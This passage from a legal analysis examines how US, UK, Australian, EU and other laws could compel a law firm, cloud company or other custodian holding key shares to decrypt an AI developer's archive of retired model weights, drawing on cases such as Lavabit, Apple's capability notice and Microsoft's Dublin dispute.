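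Microsoft told Forbes that it gets about 20 requests for recovery keys a year and provides them when it receives a valid legal order. In many cases it cannot help because the user never stored the key on its servers. Users can keep their keys on their own devices, but the news report *Microsoft gave FBI a set of BitLocker encryption keys* says that Windows uploads them to Microsoft by default. Many people may therefore have given Microsoft a key without thinking about it.

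The warrant let the FBI avoid a Fifth Amendment dispute with the suspects. It was also narrower than the demand on Lavabit because each recovery key belongs to a particular drive. Microsoft could therefore comply without endangering its other customers. An archive that uses separate data keys can limit exposure in the same way.

### What an outside firm would have to hand over

Lavabit and Microsoft had usable keys and had to produce them. Apple did not have the passcodes, so the government could ask only for other help, and no high court has set the limits of that help since 1977. Congress made a similar distinction in CALEA, which requires a telephone carrier to decrypt a customer's communications only if it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. A phone maker can largely avoid such demands by designing its products so that it never has a key. A developer that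 promises to preserve its models cannot avoid them to the same extent, because someone must be able to decrypt the models.

In the example archive, the law firm holds one share of the wrapping key. A grand jury could subpoena the share even though nobody suspects the firm of anything, and a judge could hold the firm in contempt if it refused. The firm's promise of confidentiality to the developer would not normally excuse a refusal. But the firm could produce only its own share, so the government would have to obtain two more elsewhere.

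The firm would be much more exposed if it stored the whole wrapping key. It could offer to unwrap only the data key for the model under investigation, and it should make the offer early and in a form investigators can check. If they insisted on the wrapping key, the firm could raise Lavabit's objection that the demand was too broad. That objection failed at trial, but no appeals court has rejected it.

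A developer could instead encrypt the key before depositing it, so that the firm cannot read it. The firm would then be in the same position as Microsoft when a customer has kept the recovery key at home. It could hand over only the encrypted copy, and investigators would still have to go to the developer. This gives the developer more control, but the deposit is useless if the developer disappears and nobody else can decrypt it.

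Investigators might also use the All Writs Act to seek more than the firm already holds, such as help operating the archive's decryption system. The firm is closer to such a case than Apple was to Feng's, because it accepted payment to guard the data the warrant covers. Its best argument would probably be that its help is unnecessary, since a court has little reason to compel the firm if the developer is able and willing to decrypt the model. That argument fails if the developer is the suspect or refuses to cooperate.

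### Whether the firm may warn the developer

US law generally allows a company to tell a client that it has received an order. The federal rule on grand jury secrecy binds jurors, court staff and prosecutors, but not witnesses, so a firm that receives a subpoena may normally tell the client. A developer can therefore require prompt notice in its contract with the firm, so that it has time to ask a judge to cancel or narrow the demand.

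Under section 2705(b) of the Stored Communications Act, a judge can forbid a provider from telling anyone about a warrant, subpoena or court order for as long as the judge considers appropriate. The judge must have reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee, lead to evidence being destroyed or witnesses being intimidated, or otherwise seriously jeopardise an investigation. Orders under the Pen/Trap Statute also require secrecy. When Levison closed Lavabit, he told customers that he would not become "complicit in crimes against the American people", but did not say what had happened.

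Section 2705(b) covers companies that provide electronic communication services, or that offer computer storage or processing to the public. That probably includes a cloud company that stores a developer's wrapping key, but probably not a law firm with a hardware token in its safe. Prosecutors might instead ask for a secrecy order against the firm under the All Writs Act. The firm could answer, as Apple did in Brooklyn, that a court should not create a power that Congress has given only for other kinds of business.

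Without a secrecy order, the firm can tell the developer about a subpoena so that the developer can challenge it. But the firm still risks prosecution for obstructing justice if it gives a warning to help the developer destroy the weights before officers arrive.

Secrecy orders matter most when one cloud company stores both the ciphertext and a usable wrapping key, because investigators could then open the archive with a single warrant and without the developer's knowledge. If the company holds only one share of the key, investigators would need two more custodians to comply and stay silent, at least one of them from outside the law firm and the cloud company.

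## Orders to build or keep a means of access, 2016–2026

A company that never had a customer's key has little to hand over when a warrant arrives. The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 and a 2018 Australian law let governments order providers to build or keep the ability to help with future warrants. Both laws mainly concern communications services. No court seems to have applied either law to archived model weights, so any conclusion about weights is an inference.

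### How a UK technical capability notice works

Section 253 of the 2016 Act gives the power to a Secretary of State, in practice usually the Home Secretary.

1. She identifies a "relevant operator", which means a postal or telecommunications operator or someone who plans to become one. The operator can be outside the UK.
2. She consults the operator and considers the likely benefits, the number of users affected, the cost and whether the change is technically feasible.
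3. She decides that the notice is necessary to make sure the operator can help with future warrants, and that its demands are proportionate.
4. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, reviews that decision. If the Commissioner refuses approval, she can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide.
5. The operator must then comply, or refer the notice back to her for review. To confirm or vary the notice after a review, she needs the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's approval.

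The notice can impose only the kinds of duty listed in 2018 regulations. One is to remove encryption applied by or on behalf of the operator, where this is reasonably practicable. To obtain data, the authorities need a separate authorisation, such as a warrant to intercept messages or to interfere with equipment.

The operator and its staff may not reveal that a notice exists, or what it requires, without the Secretary of State's permission. The duty also covers people engaged for the operator's business, so it could bind a law firm paid to hold a key share.

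Parliament amended these rules in the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024. An operator still does not have to comply with a notice under review, but during the review it must not make changes that would reduce its ability to help the authorities. The Secretary of State can also require some operators, without a Judicial Commissioner's approval, to report relevant changes to their services before making them. The definition of an operator now includes a company that runs a system entirely abroad if someone else uses it to serve people in the UK. As a safeguard, a notice now lapses after two years unless a Judicial Commissioner approves its renewal.

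### Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 created three ways to seek help from a "designated communications provider".

| Instrument | Who issues it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | The head of an intelligence or law enforcement agency | Asks for help, which the provider may refuse |
| Technical assistance notice | The head of the domestic security service or a law enforcement agency | Requires help that the provider can already give |
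| Technical capability notice | The Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval | Requires the provider to build a new ability to help |

None of the three replaces a warrant where the authorities would otherwise need one. The Attorney-General must normally consult the provider for 28 days before issuing a capability notice, and the provider can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a former senior judge. Disclosing a request or notice without authorisation can carry up to five years in prison.

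Neither a request nor a notice may make a provider build a "systemic weakness" into its encryption or stop it from repairing one. The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that affects a whole class of technology, but excludes one introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. Critics have argued that "a whole class of technology" is too vague to protect much, but the Act also specifies that the ban covers building a new ability to decrypt and any step that would create a material risk of unauthorised access to other people's secure information. A capability notice also cannot require a provider to develop a way to remove its own encryption.

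As written, Australian law therefore gives a provider more protection than UK law. The UK's 2016 Act has no similar ban and leaves it to the Secretary of State and the Judicial Commissioner to decide whether weakening a service is proportionate.

### Apple and the first notice

The best-known UK notice concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional Apple iCloud setting that encrypts most of a user's files so that only the user's own devices can decrypt them. On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had served Apple with a notice in January requiring a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material. The newspaper expected Apple to withdraw Advanced Data Protection from the UK, but said this would not meet the demand for access to data in other countries, according to the summary in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson,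 2025).

Apple stopped offering the setting to new UK users that month, according to BusinessLIVE's *Watchdog confirms Apple will appeal against UK ‘back door’ order* (2025). People who had already turned it on could apparently keep it. Alexander Cohen, who writes about Apple, explained in a comment under Schneier's *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* (2026) that only a user's trusted devices can change the setting, so Apple's servers cannot turn it off.

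Apple also brought a claim in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court for complaints about surveillance. The Home Office asked the tribunal not to announce that a hearing was taking place. The tribunal called this "a truly extraordinary step" and listed the hearing publicly, without the parties' names. On 7 April 2025 it rejected the Home Office's argument that naming the parties and the subject of the case would harm national security, even though it had to accept the government's assessment of that harm unless the assessment was irrational or legally flawed. The judges, Singh and Johnson, gave their reasons only in a private judgment and would not say whether the press reports of a notice were accurate.

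The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty, together with two individuals, had filed their own complaint the day before the hearing. In July the tribunal told the government to agree "assumed facts" with Apple as the basis for a seven-day hearing in early 2026, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. The judges could then discuss the law in public without anyone confirming that a notice existed.

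Court papers described the demand in more detail. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that the demand covered users anywhere in the world and several categories of data in iCloud backups. It required Apple to remove electronic protection where "reasonably practicable" and provide data under a warrant. This wording leaves room for argument about Advanced Data Protection, because Apple wrote the software but the user's device applies the encryption and Apple never receives the key.

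### The second notice and the ruling of November 2026

American officials objected that the notice exposed US citizens' data. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop the notice. But on 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September. This one applied only to UK users. *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a Reuters report published by the Jerusalem Post, dates the second notice to July.

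On 6 October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances". Computer Weekly quoted Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer, who thought Apple might have decided that it was unlikely to defeat a notice limited to UK users. Apple did eventually challenge such a notice, in a second complaint filed in July 2026. On 4 August Liberty (2026) announced that the tribunal had told the campaign groups about the complaint.

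The Home Office continued to neither confirm nor deny that it had served a notice. The Information Commissioner upheld this position in February 2026, rejecting a complaint about a freedom of information request. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) found that the Home Office could rely on an exemption for information about security bodies.

The tribunal disagreed, ruling on 19 November 2026 that the parties could publicly confirm that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice. The judgment, by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), followed a three-part hearing in September. All the parties attended the first part, the campaign groups had to leave for the second, and Apple also had to leave for the third. A lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal made arguments for whoever was absent. The judges also issued two judgments that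 remain secret.

The Home Office had argued that confirmation would help hostile actors. The tribunal found that the government had not shown any such harm, mainly because officials had already departed from their own policy. *The Times* and the *Financial Times* had cited government sources, and the tribunal inferred that the government had authorised those briefings (Crane, 2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*). The Home Office said leak investigations had found no source but gave the tribunal no details of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The judges added that anyone could find the answer by asking Google's chatbot.

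The government had also let Apple brief senior US officials, but it closely controlled those conversations. Carmichael and colleagues quote a letter to the tribunal from Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson, which says Apple had told Congress that it could brief the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but could not discuss the details with Congress.

The ruling may not help another company much, because Apple's notice was already widely known and the government's own conduct had undermined its case for secrecy. An AI developer whose notice had never leaked would have a much weaker argument against secrecy. It might be unable to tell its users, or even the outside custodians of its keys, why it had changed its archive.

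The contents of Apple's notice remain secret for now, although the judges did not accept that every detail must stay secret. The ruling left the notice in force. UK users who do not have Advanced Data Protection still cannot turn it on, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

### What the tribunal will decide in 2027

The tribunal had planned to hear the campaign groups' case in December 2026, but the parties agreed that this was no longer practical and expect a hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple has five grounds of challenge. According to Stanciuc, the tribunal can decide two of them entirely in public:

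- whether the power extends to interception outside the UK
- whether the Home Secretary can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers

A victory for Apple on the first would probably help developers who keep their archives in the United States, at least against notices about interception. The second may matter less to them, because they encrypt archives to protect their own files, not as a service to customers.

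### The government's case and *Podchasov v. Russia*

The Home Office argues that encryption should not put evidence beyond the reach of a lawful warrant. In a statement quoted in The Independent's *Home Office loses bid to keep Apple legal challenge private*, it said its investigatory powers had saved lives and prevented terrorist plots, and "must be sustained as technology changes". It objected to companies making "unilateral moves" that prevent investigations into terrorism or serious child abuse. It also denies seeking blanket access. Silicon UK's *Court Rejects UK Government Bid For Secrecy On Apple Case* reports the Home Office's assurance that investigators would need authorisation to view each account.

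Apple objects, as it did over the San Bernardino phone, that others could exploit whatever it builds. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since the Home Office is describing how many accounts its officers would read, while Apple is concerned about how many the change would make less secure. A warrant can limit officers to one person's accounts, but the change could still make every user of the service less secure.

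The European Court of Human Rights considered this problem in *Podchasov v. Russia*, decided in February 2024. In 2017 Russia's Federal Security Service had ordered the messaging company Telegram to provide the information needed to decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism. The six had used Telegram's end-to-end encrypted chats, and the company refused, saying it could not comply without weakening the encryption for everyone. Russian courts fined Telegram and ordered internet providers to block its service. Anton Podchasov and other Telegram users challenged the disclosure order in Russia and lost.

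The European Court of Human Rights held that Russian law violated the right to respect for private life and correspondence, partly because it required companies to store everybody's messages and gave the security services access without adequate safeguards. The court also found the duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages disproportionate, because it risked forcing companies to weaken encryption for all users. Russia had left the Council of Europe in 2022, but the court could still rule on earlier events.

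UK courts must take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it. The government can fairly point out that UK law has much stronger safeguards than Russian law. This is a good answer to the criticism about access and storage, but a weaker one on encryption, because a judge's approval does not make a weakened system any harder to attack. The government's best argument on encryption is probably the factual claim that Apple could design a means of access that did not seriously endanger other users, though security experts generally doubt this.

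*Podchasov* would help an AI developer less than it helps Apple, because weights are not private correspondence and a new key to an archive would not expose other users' messages. The developer could still argue that a stolen model might harm the public, but that argument concerns proportionality more than the right Podchasov relied on.

### Would the UK power reach an AI developer's archive?

An AI developer that offers a chat service in the UK is probably a telecommunications operator under the 2016 Act. The Act covers services that help people create, manage or store communications sent over an electronic network. It defines communications to include signals between a person and a thing, which seems to fit a user's conversation with a model.

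A notice could not necessarily cover everything the developer owns, because the Secretary of State has to link it to assistance that the developer could be required to give under one of the Act's warrants or authorisations. Some of these suit weights better than others.

- An interception warrant is for communications. The Act defines these as including "data of any description", so the government could argue that weights a developer had sent to a cloud company were a stored communication. The argument is strained, and it is weaker still for files that never left the developer's own offline store.
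- An authorisation for communications data covers facts such as who contacted whom. Weights are plainly something else.
- An equipment interference warrant lets the authorities get into computers and other devices to obtain communications or "any other information". Weights fit this wording easily.

The government's best route would therefore be a notice about equipment interference. The Secretary of State could serve one on a developer in San Francisco but could not go to court to enforce it, because the Act allows court enforcement against someone outside the UK only for notices about interception or communications data. She could go to court to enforce the notice against a developer with its archive and key custodians in London.

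Suppose the company that owns the example archive is British and receives such a notice. The notice might require the company and its staff to keep the three shares that already let them open the archive. Before moving one of those shares to a foreign custodian, the company might have to tell the Home Office, and the notice could forbid the move. Unlike Apple, the company could not reply that it has no way to decrypt the data.

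A section 253 notice covering archived model weights seems unlikely. Investigators may want the messages of many different Apple users every year, which gives them a reason to seek a permanent capability. They would rarely need a retired model, and if they had the encrypted files, they could use a section 49 notice under RIPA. A government that wanted regular access to archived models for safety testing could not easily use section 253, because that power exists to support surveillance warrants.

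The legal position of a firm that stores keys depends on what else it does. A cloud company that stores data for UK customers is probably an operator. If it encrypted the weights itself, a notice could require it to be able to decrypt them. If the developer encrypted them before uploading, the cloud company would not seem to have a duty to remove the encryption, because it did not apply it. A law firm does not provide a communications service by storing a token in its safe. The government could point out that the Act also covers anyone who controls a telecommunication system in the UK, which might literally include the firm's office network. But the token is not part of that network, and the 2018 regulations generally exempt services with no more than 10,000 UK users from the interception duties.

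### Would the Australian powers reach it?

Australia's definition of a provider is broader in some ways. It includes anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one end-user in Australia, and anyone who develops software for such a service. A developer whose chat service is open to Australians would almost certainly qualify. A cloud company that stores the developer's keys might also qualify, because the Act covers services that support an electronic service. A law firm might qualify because it has a website, but a notice could then seek only help connected with that website.

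The same limit could protect the archive, because help must relate to the activities that make the developer a provider, such as running its chat service. The connection is obvious for a model the service still uses, but much weaker for one the developer retired years ago and keeps offline.

If a court accepted the connection, a technical assistance notice would be a more serious threat than a capability notice. The assistance notice could require the company to decrypt one model with the three shares it already has, provided the authorities had any warrant they needed. A capability notice could not make the company create a sixth share for the government if the purpose was to remove the archive's encryption.

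The company might also object that a sixth share is a systemic weakness because it would open all twenty models. This objection is less certain, because the government could reply that the archive belongs to one company, which the law treats as a person, and that a weakness in one company's archive does not affect a whole class of technology. The specific ban on developing a way to remove encryption is therefore the company's better defence.

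## Other countries' laws and orders that cross borders, 1958–2026

Moving a key share abroad changes which courts can order its custodian to use it, but rarely puts the share beyond the reach of every court. Many countries can compel someone who is not a suspect to help investigators read encrypted data, and a court in the developer's own country may order the developer to retrieve the share. Legislatures wrote these rules for computers, communications and business records. No court in the ten places compared below seems to have applied such rules to archived model weights, so what this section says about archives is inference.

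### Which countries can compel a custodian who is not a suspect

The table lists each place's main power over keys or passwords in criminal or security investigations. Most places also have other powers, such as Australia's capability notices.

| Place | Power | Who can receive an order | Who approves it | Maximum penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Penal Code, art. 434-15-2: hand over or use a key | Anyone who knows the key, if the encryption may have served a crime | Prosecutor or investigating judge, or police acting under them | 3 years and €270,000, or 5 years and €450,000 if the key could have prevented a crime |
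| Belgium | Code of Criminal Procedure, art. 88quater: explain how to get readable data | Anyone who seems to have special knowledge of the system or its encryption | Investigating judge | 3 years, or 5 if the help could have prevented a crime (2016 text) |
| Netherlands | Code of Criminal Procedure, arts 125k and 126nh: give access or decrypt | Anyone likely to know how the data is protected, except the suspect | Prosecutor, or the official in charge of a search | 3 months |
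| Ireland | Theft and Fraud Offences Act 2001, s. 48: give a password or make data readable | Anyone at the searched premises who appears to have lawful access | District Court judge, by search warrant | 6 months |
| Germany | Code of Criminal Procedure, ss. 70, 95 and 161a: testify or hand over evidence | Witnesses and holders of evidence, but not the accused | Prosecutor or court; only a judge can order detention | 6 months' detention |
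| Switzerland | Criminal Procedure Code, arts 163 and 265: testify or hand over evidence | Witnesses and holders of evidence, but not the accused | Prosecutor or court | Fine of CHF 10,000 |
| India | Information Technology Act 2000, s. 69: help to decrypt | Subscribers, intermediaries and anyone in charge of a computer | Normally the top home affairs official of the national or state government | 7 years |
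| Australia | Crimes Act 1914, s. 3LA: give information or help | Suspects, owners, users, administrators, employees and contractors who know the computer or its protection | Magistrate | 5 years, or 10 in serious cases |
| Hong Kong | National security rules, Schedule 1: give a password or help | Suspects, and anyone who controls, uses or may access the equipment, or knows its password | Normally a magistrate | 1 year and HK$100,000 |
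| China | Counter-Terrorism Law, art. 18: give technical help, including decryption | Telecoms and internet companies | The police or state security body itself | Fines, and 15 days' detention for responsible staff |

Germany and Switzerland have no general law that makes people surrender keys, so they rely on older duties to testify and hand over evidence. A prosecutor could summon a custodian as a witness and ask for her passphrase, or demand the hardware token that holds her share of the key. The Swiss fine for refusing is small, but the authorities can also search for the token.

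Australian law fits an outside custodian most closely. A magistrate can name a person whom the computer's owner has engaged under a contract for services, if that person knows how the computer works or how the owner protects its data. A firm that stores a key share for a fee has that kind of contract. The Irish power is narrower because it covers only people at the premises that the police are searching. If the ciphertext were in a Dublin data centre and the custodian worked across the city, the police would probably need a separate warrant for her office.

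The French offence applies only where someone may have used the encryption to prepare, facilitate or commit a crime, which may protect custodians. A developer that encrypts a retired model to keep thieves out has not done that, even if the model is evidence of something else. French investigators would then have to rely on their general power to demand information, and the fine for ignoring such a demand is only €3,750.

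In India, an official rather than a judge approves decryption orders. Under rules made in 2009, an order can require a key holder either to disclose the key or to help with decryption. China's decryption duty names only telecoms and internet companies. Its National Intelligence Law does not mention keys, but it requires organisations and citizens in general to support intelligence work, so a custodian in China would have little legal ground for refusing.

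Hong Kong's power is the newest in the table. Its police could already search electronic equipment in national security cases, but until 23 March 2026 the rules did not let them demand a password. According to the Hong Kong government's *2026 Implementation Rules for Amending the Implementation Rules for Article 43* (2026), the new duty extends to anyone an officer reasonably believes knows the password. Police could therefore demand that a custodian give them the password to a computer she has never used. They normally need a magistrate's warrant for the search first, as the Hong Kong government stressed after critics objected. According to the South China Morning Post, officers above the rank of assistant commissioner can also use the power.

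In Hong Kong, a person cannot refuse such a demand on the grounds of self-incrimination. Prosecutors generally cannot use the act of supplying a password as evidence against that person, but they can use whatever they find with it. The government cites the English ruling in *R v S and A* and a 2025 Irish Supreme Court decision, *Poptoshev v Director of Public Prosecutions*, in support of this compromise. A custodian who knowingly gives a false password faces up to three years in prison, compared with up to one year for giving no password.

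### What an exemption for suspects is worth

The Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland do not make suspects unlock their own data. In Belgium, an investigating judge can order a suspect to reveal a passcode but cannot order him to operate the computer.

These exemptions usually don't protect an outside custodian. They protect people from having to incriminate themselves, and a firm that has merely stored a key share has done nothing incriminating. The exemptions may even make investigators more interested in the firm. Suppose Dutch prosecutors suspect a developer of fraud and want to examine one of its retired models. They cannot order the developer to decrypt it, but if three outside firms each hold a key share, they can order all three to help. If the developer had kept every share, the prosecutors could have ordered help only from employees who were not suspects themselves.

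A law firm has stronger grounds to refuse than most custodians, because lawyers in many countries may keep what clients tell them in confidence secret. But guarding a token is more like running a bank's safe-deposit boxes than giving legal advice, so a court could well decide that legal privilege does not cover it. Hong Kong's new rules also make claiming privilege risky in national security cases, because anyone who claims it over material on a seized device must give the police any password they need to copy that material. If the person does not, the rules treat that part of the claim as withdrawn.

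### American orders for things held abroad

A US court with jurisdiction over a company can order it to produce things it controls in another country, but foreign law may forbid the company to comply. The Supreme Court has considered that conflict twice, both times in civil cases about documents.

In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss holding company sought to recover property the United States had seized during the Second World War. The government demanded a Swiss bank's records, which a trial judge found the company controlled. The Swiss authorities then forbade their release under economic espionage and bank secrecy laws. The company obtained waivers and delivered more than 190,000 documents, but it could not deliver them all, and the judge dismissed its case.

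The Supreme Court agreed that Swiss law did not prevent the judge from ordering production, but it reversed the dismissal because the company had tried in good faith to comply and the threat of prosecution in Switzerland was a serious excuse. The Court said the trial judge could still draw conclusions against the company from the missing records. A foreign prohibition therefore has less effect on whether a court will order production than on how the court responds when a party doesn't comply.

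*Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987) arose from the crash of a light aircraft in Iowa. The injured pilot and passenger sued two French manufacturers and asked for their documents. The manufacturers argued that the plaintiffs had to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which one country's courts ask another's to collect evidence, and that a French statute forbade them to answer directly. The Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that the French statute did not take away an American court's power to order production. It told judges to weigh the circumstances of each case, including:

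- how important the material is to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the material originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- how far refusal would harm American interests, and compliance the other country's interests

The specificity of a demand for one named model would favor disclosure, as would the U.S. origin of many archived weights. The developer's best argument would probably be that a supervised run of the model would be enough, the same argument it could make against a section 49 notice.

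Courts can be harsher in criminal investigations. In 1982 a federal grand jury in New York demanded records from Marc Rich, a Swiss commodities company under investigation for tax evasion. A judge fined it $50,000 a day for refusing. The Swiss government seized the records in 1983 to keep them from leaving the country, but the fines eventually exceeded $20 million.

### The Microsoft case and the CLOUD Act

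Those rulings concerned companies' own records and others they controlled. It was less clear whether a warrant could cover a customer's data on a foreign server. In 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft refused to produce the messages it had stored in Dublin. The Second Circuit ruled for Microsoft in July 2016. The next day, the US Department of Justice told Congress that the ruling prevented courts from enforcing warrants against American providers for communications stored abroad.

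Congress passed the *CLOUD Act* in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the government's appeal, and the Court then dismissed the case as moot. The Act requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is located. Swire's *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) identifies control as the test that replaced location. The US Department of Justice maintains that the Act only restored pre-2016 practice and gave investigators no new authority.

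The CLOUD Act's rule on foreign data covers only providers of electronic communication or remote computing services, and only their customers' communications and information about those customers. A developer that stores its own weights on its own machines is not holding a customer's data, so the Act adds nothing to an ordinary subpoena. The Act matters when the developer is a cloud company's customer. If an American cloud company keeps the archive in Dublin, it must respond to a valid US warrant by producing what it controls there, probably including any usable wrapping key in its own key-storage service.

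The Act gives providers a special procedure for challenging an order that conflicts with foreign law, but the procedure would rarely help with an American archive. It applies only if the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident and the foreign country has an agreement with the United States under the Act. A company incorporated in the United States is a US person. Only the United Kingdom and Australia have agreements in force, according to Lawfare, so a conflict with Swiss law would not qualify even if the archive belonged to a Swiss foundation. The provider would have to rely on the older case law on such conflicts, which the Act leaves in place.

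CLOUD Act agreements also let a foreign government send its orders directly to American providers. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018) notes that the US government does not review each order. The orders must not target US persons, or target a foreigner abroad to get information about a US person. British police therefore should not be able to use the UK's agreement to obtain an American developer's archive from an American cloud company. They would have a stronger case for obtaining a British developer's archive.

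The Act deliberately leaves open what national law may require on encryption. The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) calls it "encryption neutral", as JD Supra reports. An agreement under the Act can't require providers to be able to decrypt data or prevent them from decrypting it. The British duty to remove encryption comes from the Investigatory Powers Act, not from the UK's agreement, but Lawfare criticises the UK for using that agreement to support its demand on Apple. A US Senate bill, *The Global Trust in American Online Services Act*, would bar agreements from creating further obligations, including any duty to adopt a specific system design.

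### European orders and encrypted data

Many of the laws in the table look alike because of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. The treaty obliges its members to create police powers in their own law, but grants none itself. Under Article 18, a member must be able to order a person in its territory to produce computer data in that person's possession or control. Under Article 19, it must also be able to order anyone who knows how a system works, or how its data is protected, to provide the information that investigators reasonably need to search it.

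According to the treaty's official commentary, this information may include a password, but demanding one may be unreasonable if disclosure would threaten other users or data that investigators have no authority to search. In that case, the person could supply readable data instead. This passage is useful to a custodian whose wrapping key opens twenty models when investigators want only one. However, the commentary is guidance, and the custodian would have to persuade a national court to follow it.

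The European Union has gone further for data that providers store. Its e-Evidence rules, which took effect on 18 August 2026, let an authority in one member state serve a binding order directly on a provider's representative in another. Judge-Raza (2026), in *EU e-Evidence*, calls this a major change. Ireland will probably receive many of these orders because it is a hub for big technology companies and holds large amounts of data that could matter to investigations across the EU (The Irish Times, *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre*, 2026). Providers normally have ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. Member states must be able to fine them up to 2% of worldwide turnover.

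The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* requires providers to produce encrypted data but does not oblige them to decrypt it. If a Belgian judge ordered a cloud company in Dublin to produce an archived model, the company could comply by sending it in encrypted form. To get it decrypted, the judge would need a key custodian subject to Belgian law, because the regulation does not change national powers over companies and people in each country.

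It is less clear whether the regulation covers keys that a developer stores online. Its definition of "subscriber data" excludes passwords that a user provides or creates. But it defines "content data" as any digital data that is neither subscriber data nor traffic data, and a key file in a developer's cloud account seems to fit that definition. The cloud company could produce the file without decrypting anything. However, the company could argue that lawmakers excluded passwords for a reason and probably did not mean to include them as content data. No court seems to have decided the question.

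Several other limits make the regulation a poor tool for reaching an archive:

- An order must concern a specific crime that has already taken place. For content, the crime must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Private litigants and safety regulators cannot use it.
- The data must relate to a service that the provider offers in the EU. A retired model in a developer's offline store has at best a weak connection to any such service.
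- A law firm that advises clients online is not a covered provider, because storing data is not an essential part of what it sells.

An American cloud company may also face a conflict between European and American law. US law generally bars it from giving the contents of customers' files to a foreign government unless that government has a CLOUD Act agreement. The EU has none, and DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) describes the negotiations as frozen after events in 2026. The company can object to a European order within ten days, but not merely because the data is in the United States. If the issuing authority wants to maintain the order, it is suspended while a court reviews it. The court weighs the interests behind the foreign law, the links to each country and the penalties the company might face.

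### Laws that forbid a custodian to comply

Some countries restrict what people may give to foreign courts. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a foreign order for personal data can be recognised only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual assistance treaty. Other provisions of the GDPR may still permit the transfer. A randomly generated key is not normally personal data. It is less clear whether weights are, because a model can memorise facts about people in its training data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous.

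The French blocking statute, a 1968 law that France widened in 1980, forbids anyone to disclose economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information as evidence for foreign proceedings, except through a treaty. A key to an AI company's archive seems to be technical information. The penalty is up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000. American judges have seldom let the statute stop them from ordering disclosure, partly because France has rarely enforced it. In the best-known conviction, which France's highest court upheld in 2007, a lawyer was fined €10,000 for seeking information for a case in California.

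The threat of punishment is more credible under Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code, which makes performing an official act for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission punishable by up to three years in prison. Collecting evidence is an official act in Switzerland, even when a private lawyer does it. In 2021 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an asset manager who had given clients' files to the US Department of Justice. A company may give a foreign court its own information if it is free to disclose that information, but non-public information about third parties must go through official channels. Article 273 separately prohibits giving business secrets to foreign authorities and companies.

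### A US order for a key in Zurich

Suppose a California developer keeps a complete copy of its wrapping key with its wholly owned subsidiary in Zurich. A federal court orders the developer to produce the key so that investigators can open one archived model.

The court would almost certainly find that the developer controls the key, since the developer can tell the subsidiary's managers to send it. The CLOUD Act is irrelevant because the key belongs to the developer, not to a customer. The developer could ask to supply only the data key for the model in question, and a judge following *Aérospatiale* would have good reason to agree.

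Swiss law would give the developer a modest argument at most. If an American agent or lawyer went to Zurich to take the key, that could break Article 271. If the subsidiary instead returned the developer's own key to California and the developer gave it to the court, the transfer would look more like a company using its own information. A Swiss prosecutor could still object that staff in Zurich acted only under threat of an American penalty. The developer should promptly ask the Swiss government for permission. If Switzerland refused, *Rogers* suggests that a record of real effort would reduce the sanctions, though Marc Rich's fines show that the developer should not expect to avoid them.

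Suppose instead that an independent custodian in Zurich holds the key. As with the law firm's share in the example archive, the outcome depends on the contract. The developer has a good defense in a California court only if the custodian is entitled to refuse to return the key. The Ninth Circuit considered a similar situation in *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), where a litigant wanted the American accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand to produce documents held by the Swiss firm of the same name. The court refused to order this because the American firm had no legal right to obtain the documents, even if the Swiss firm might have sent them on request.

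Some other federal courts ask whether a company has the practical ability to obtain something, not just the legal right to it. In those courts, the developer's position would be weaker if the custodian had always returned keys on request. A judge in any court could also order the developer to make a genuine request for the key, and would be suspicious if the developer had chosen the arrangement so that it could not comply.

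The court could try to order the custodian directly, but a Swiss firm with no American business could dispute the court's jurisdiction over it. An individual custodian may be easier to reach, because a federal statute allows courts to subpoena American citizens and residents who are abroad. An American living in Zurich might therefore receive an order that her Swiss colleague would not. She could then face contempt in the United States for refusing and prosecution in Switzerland for complying.

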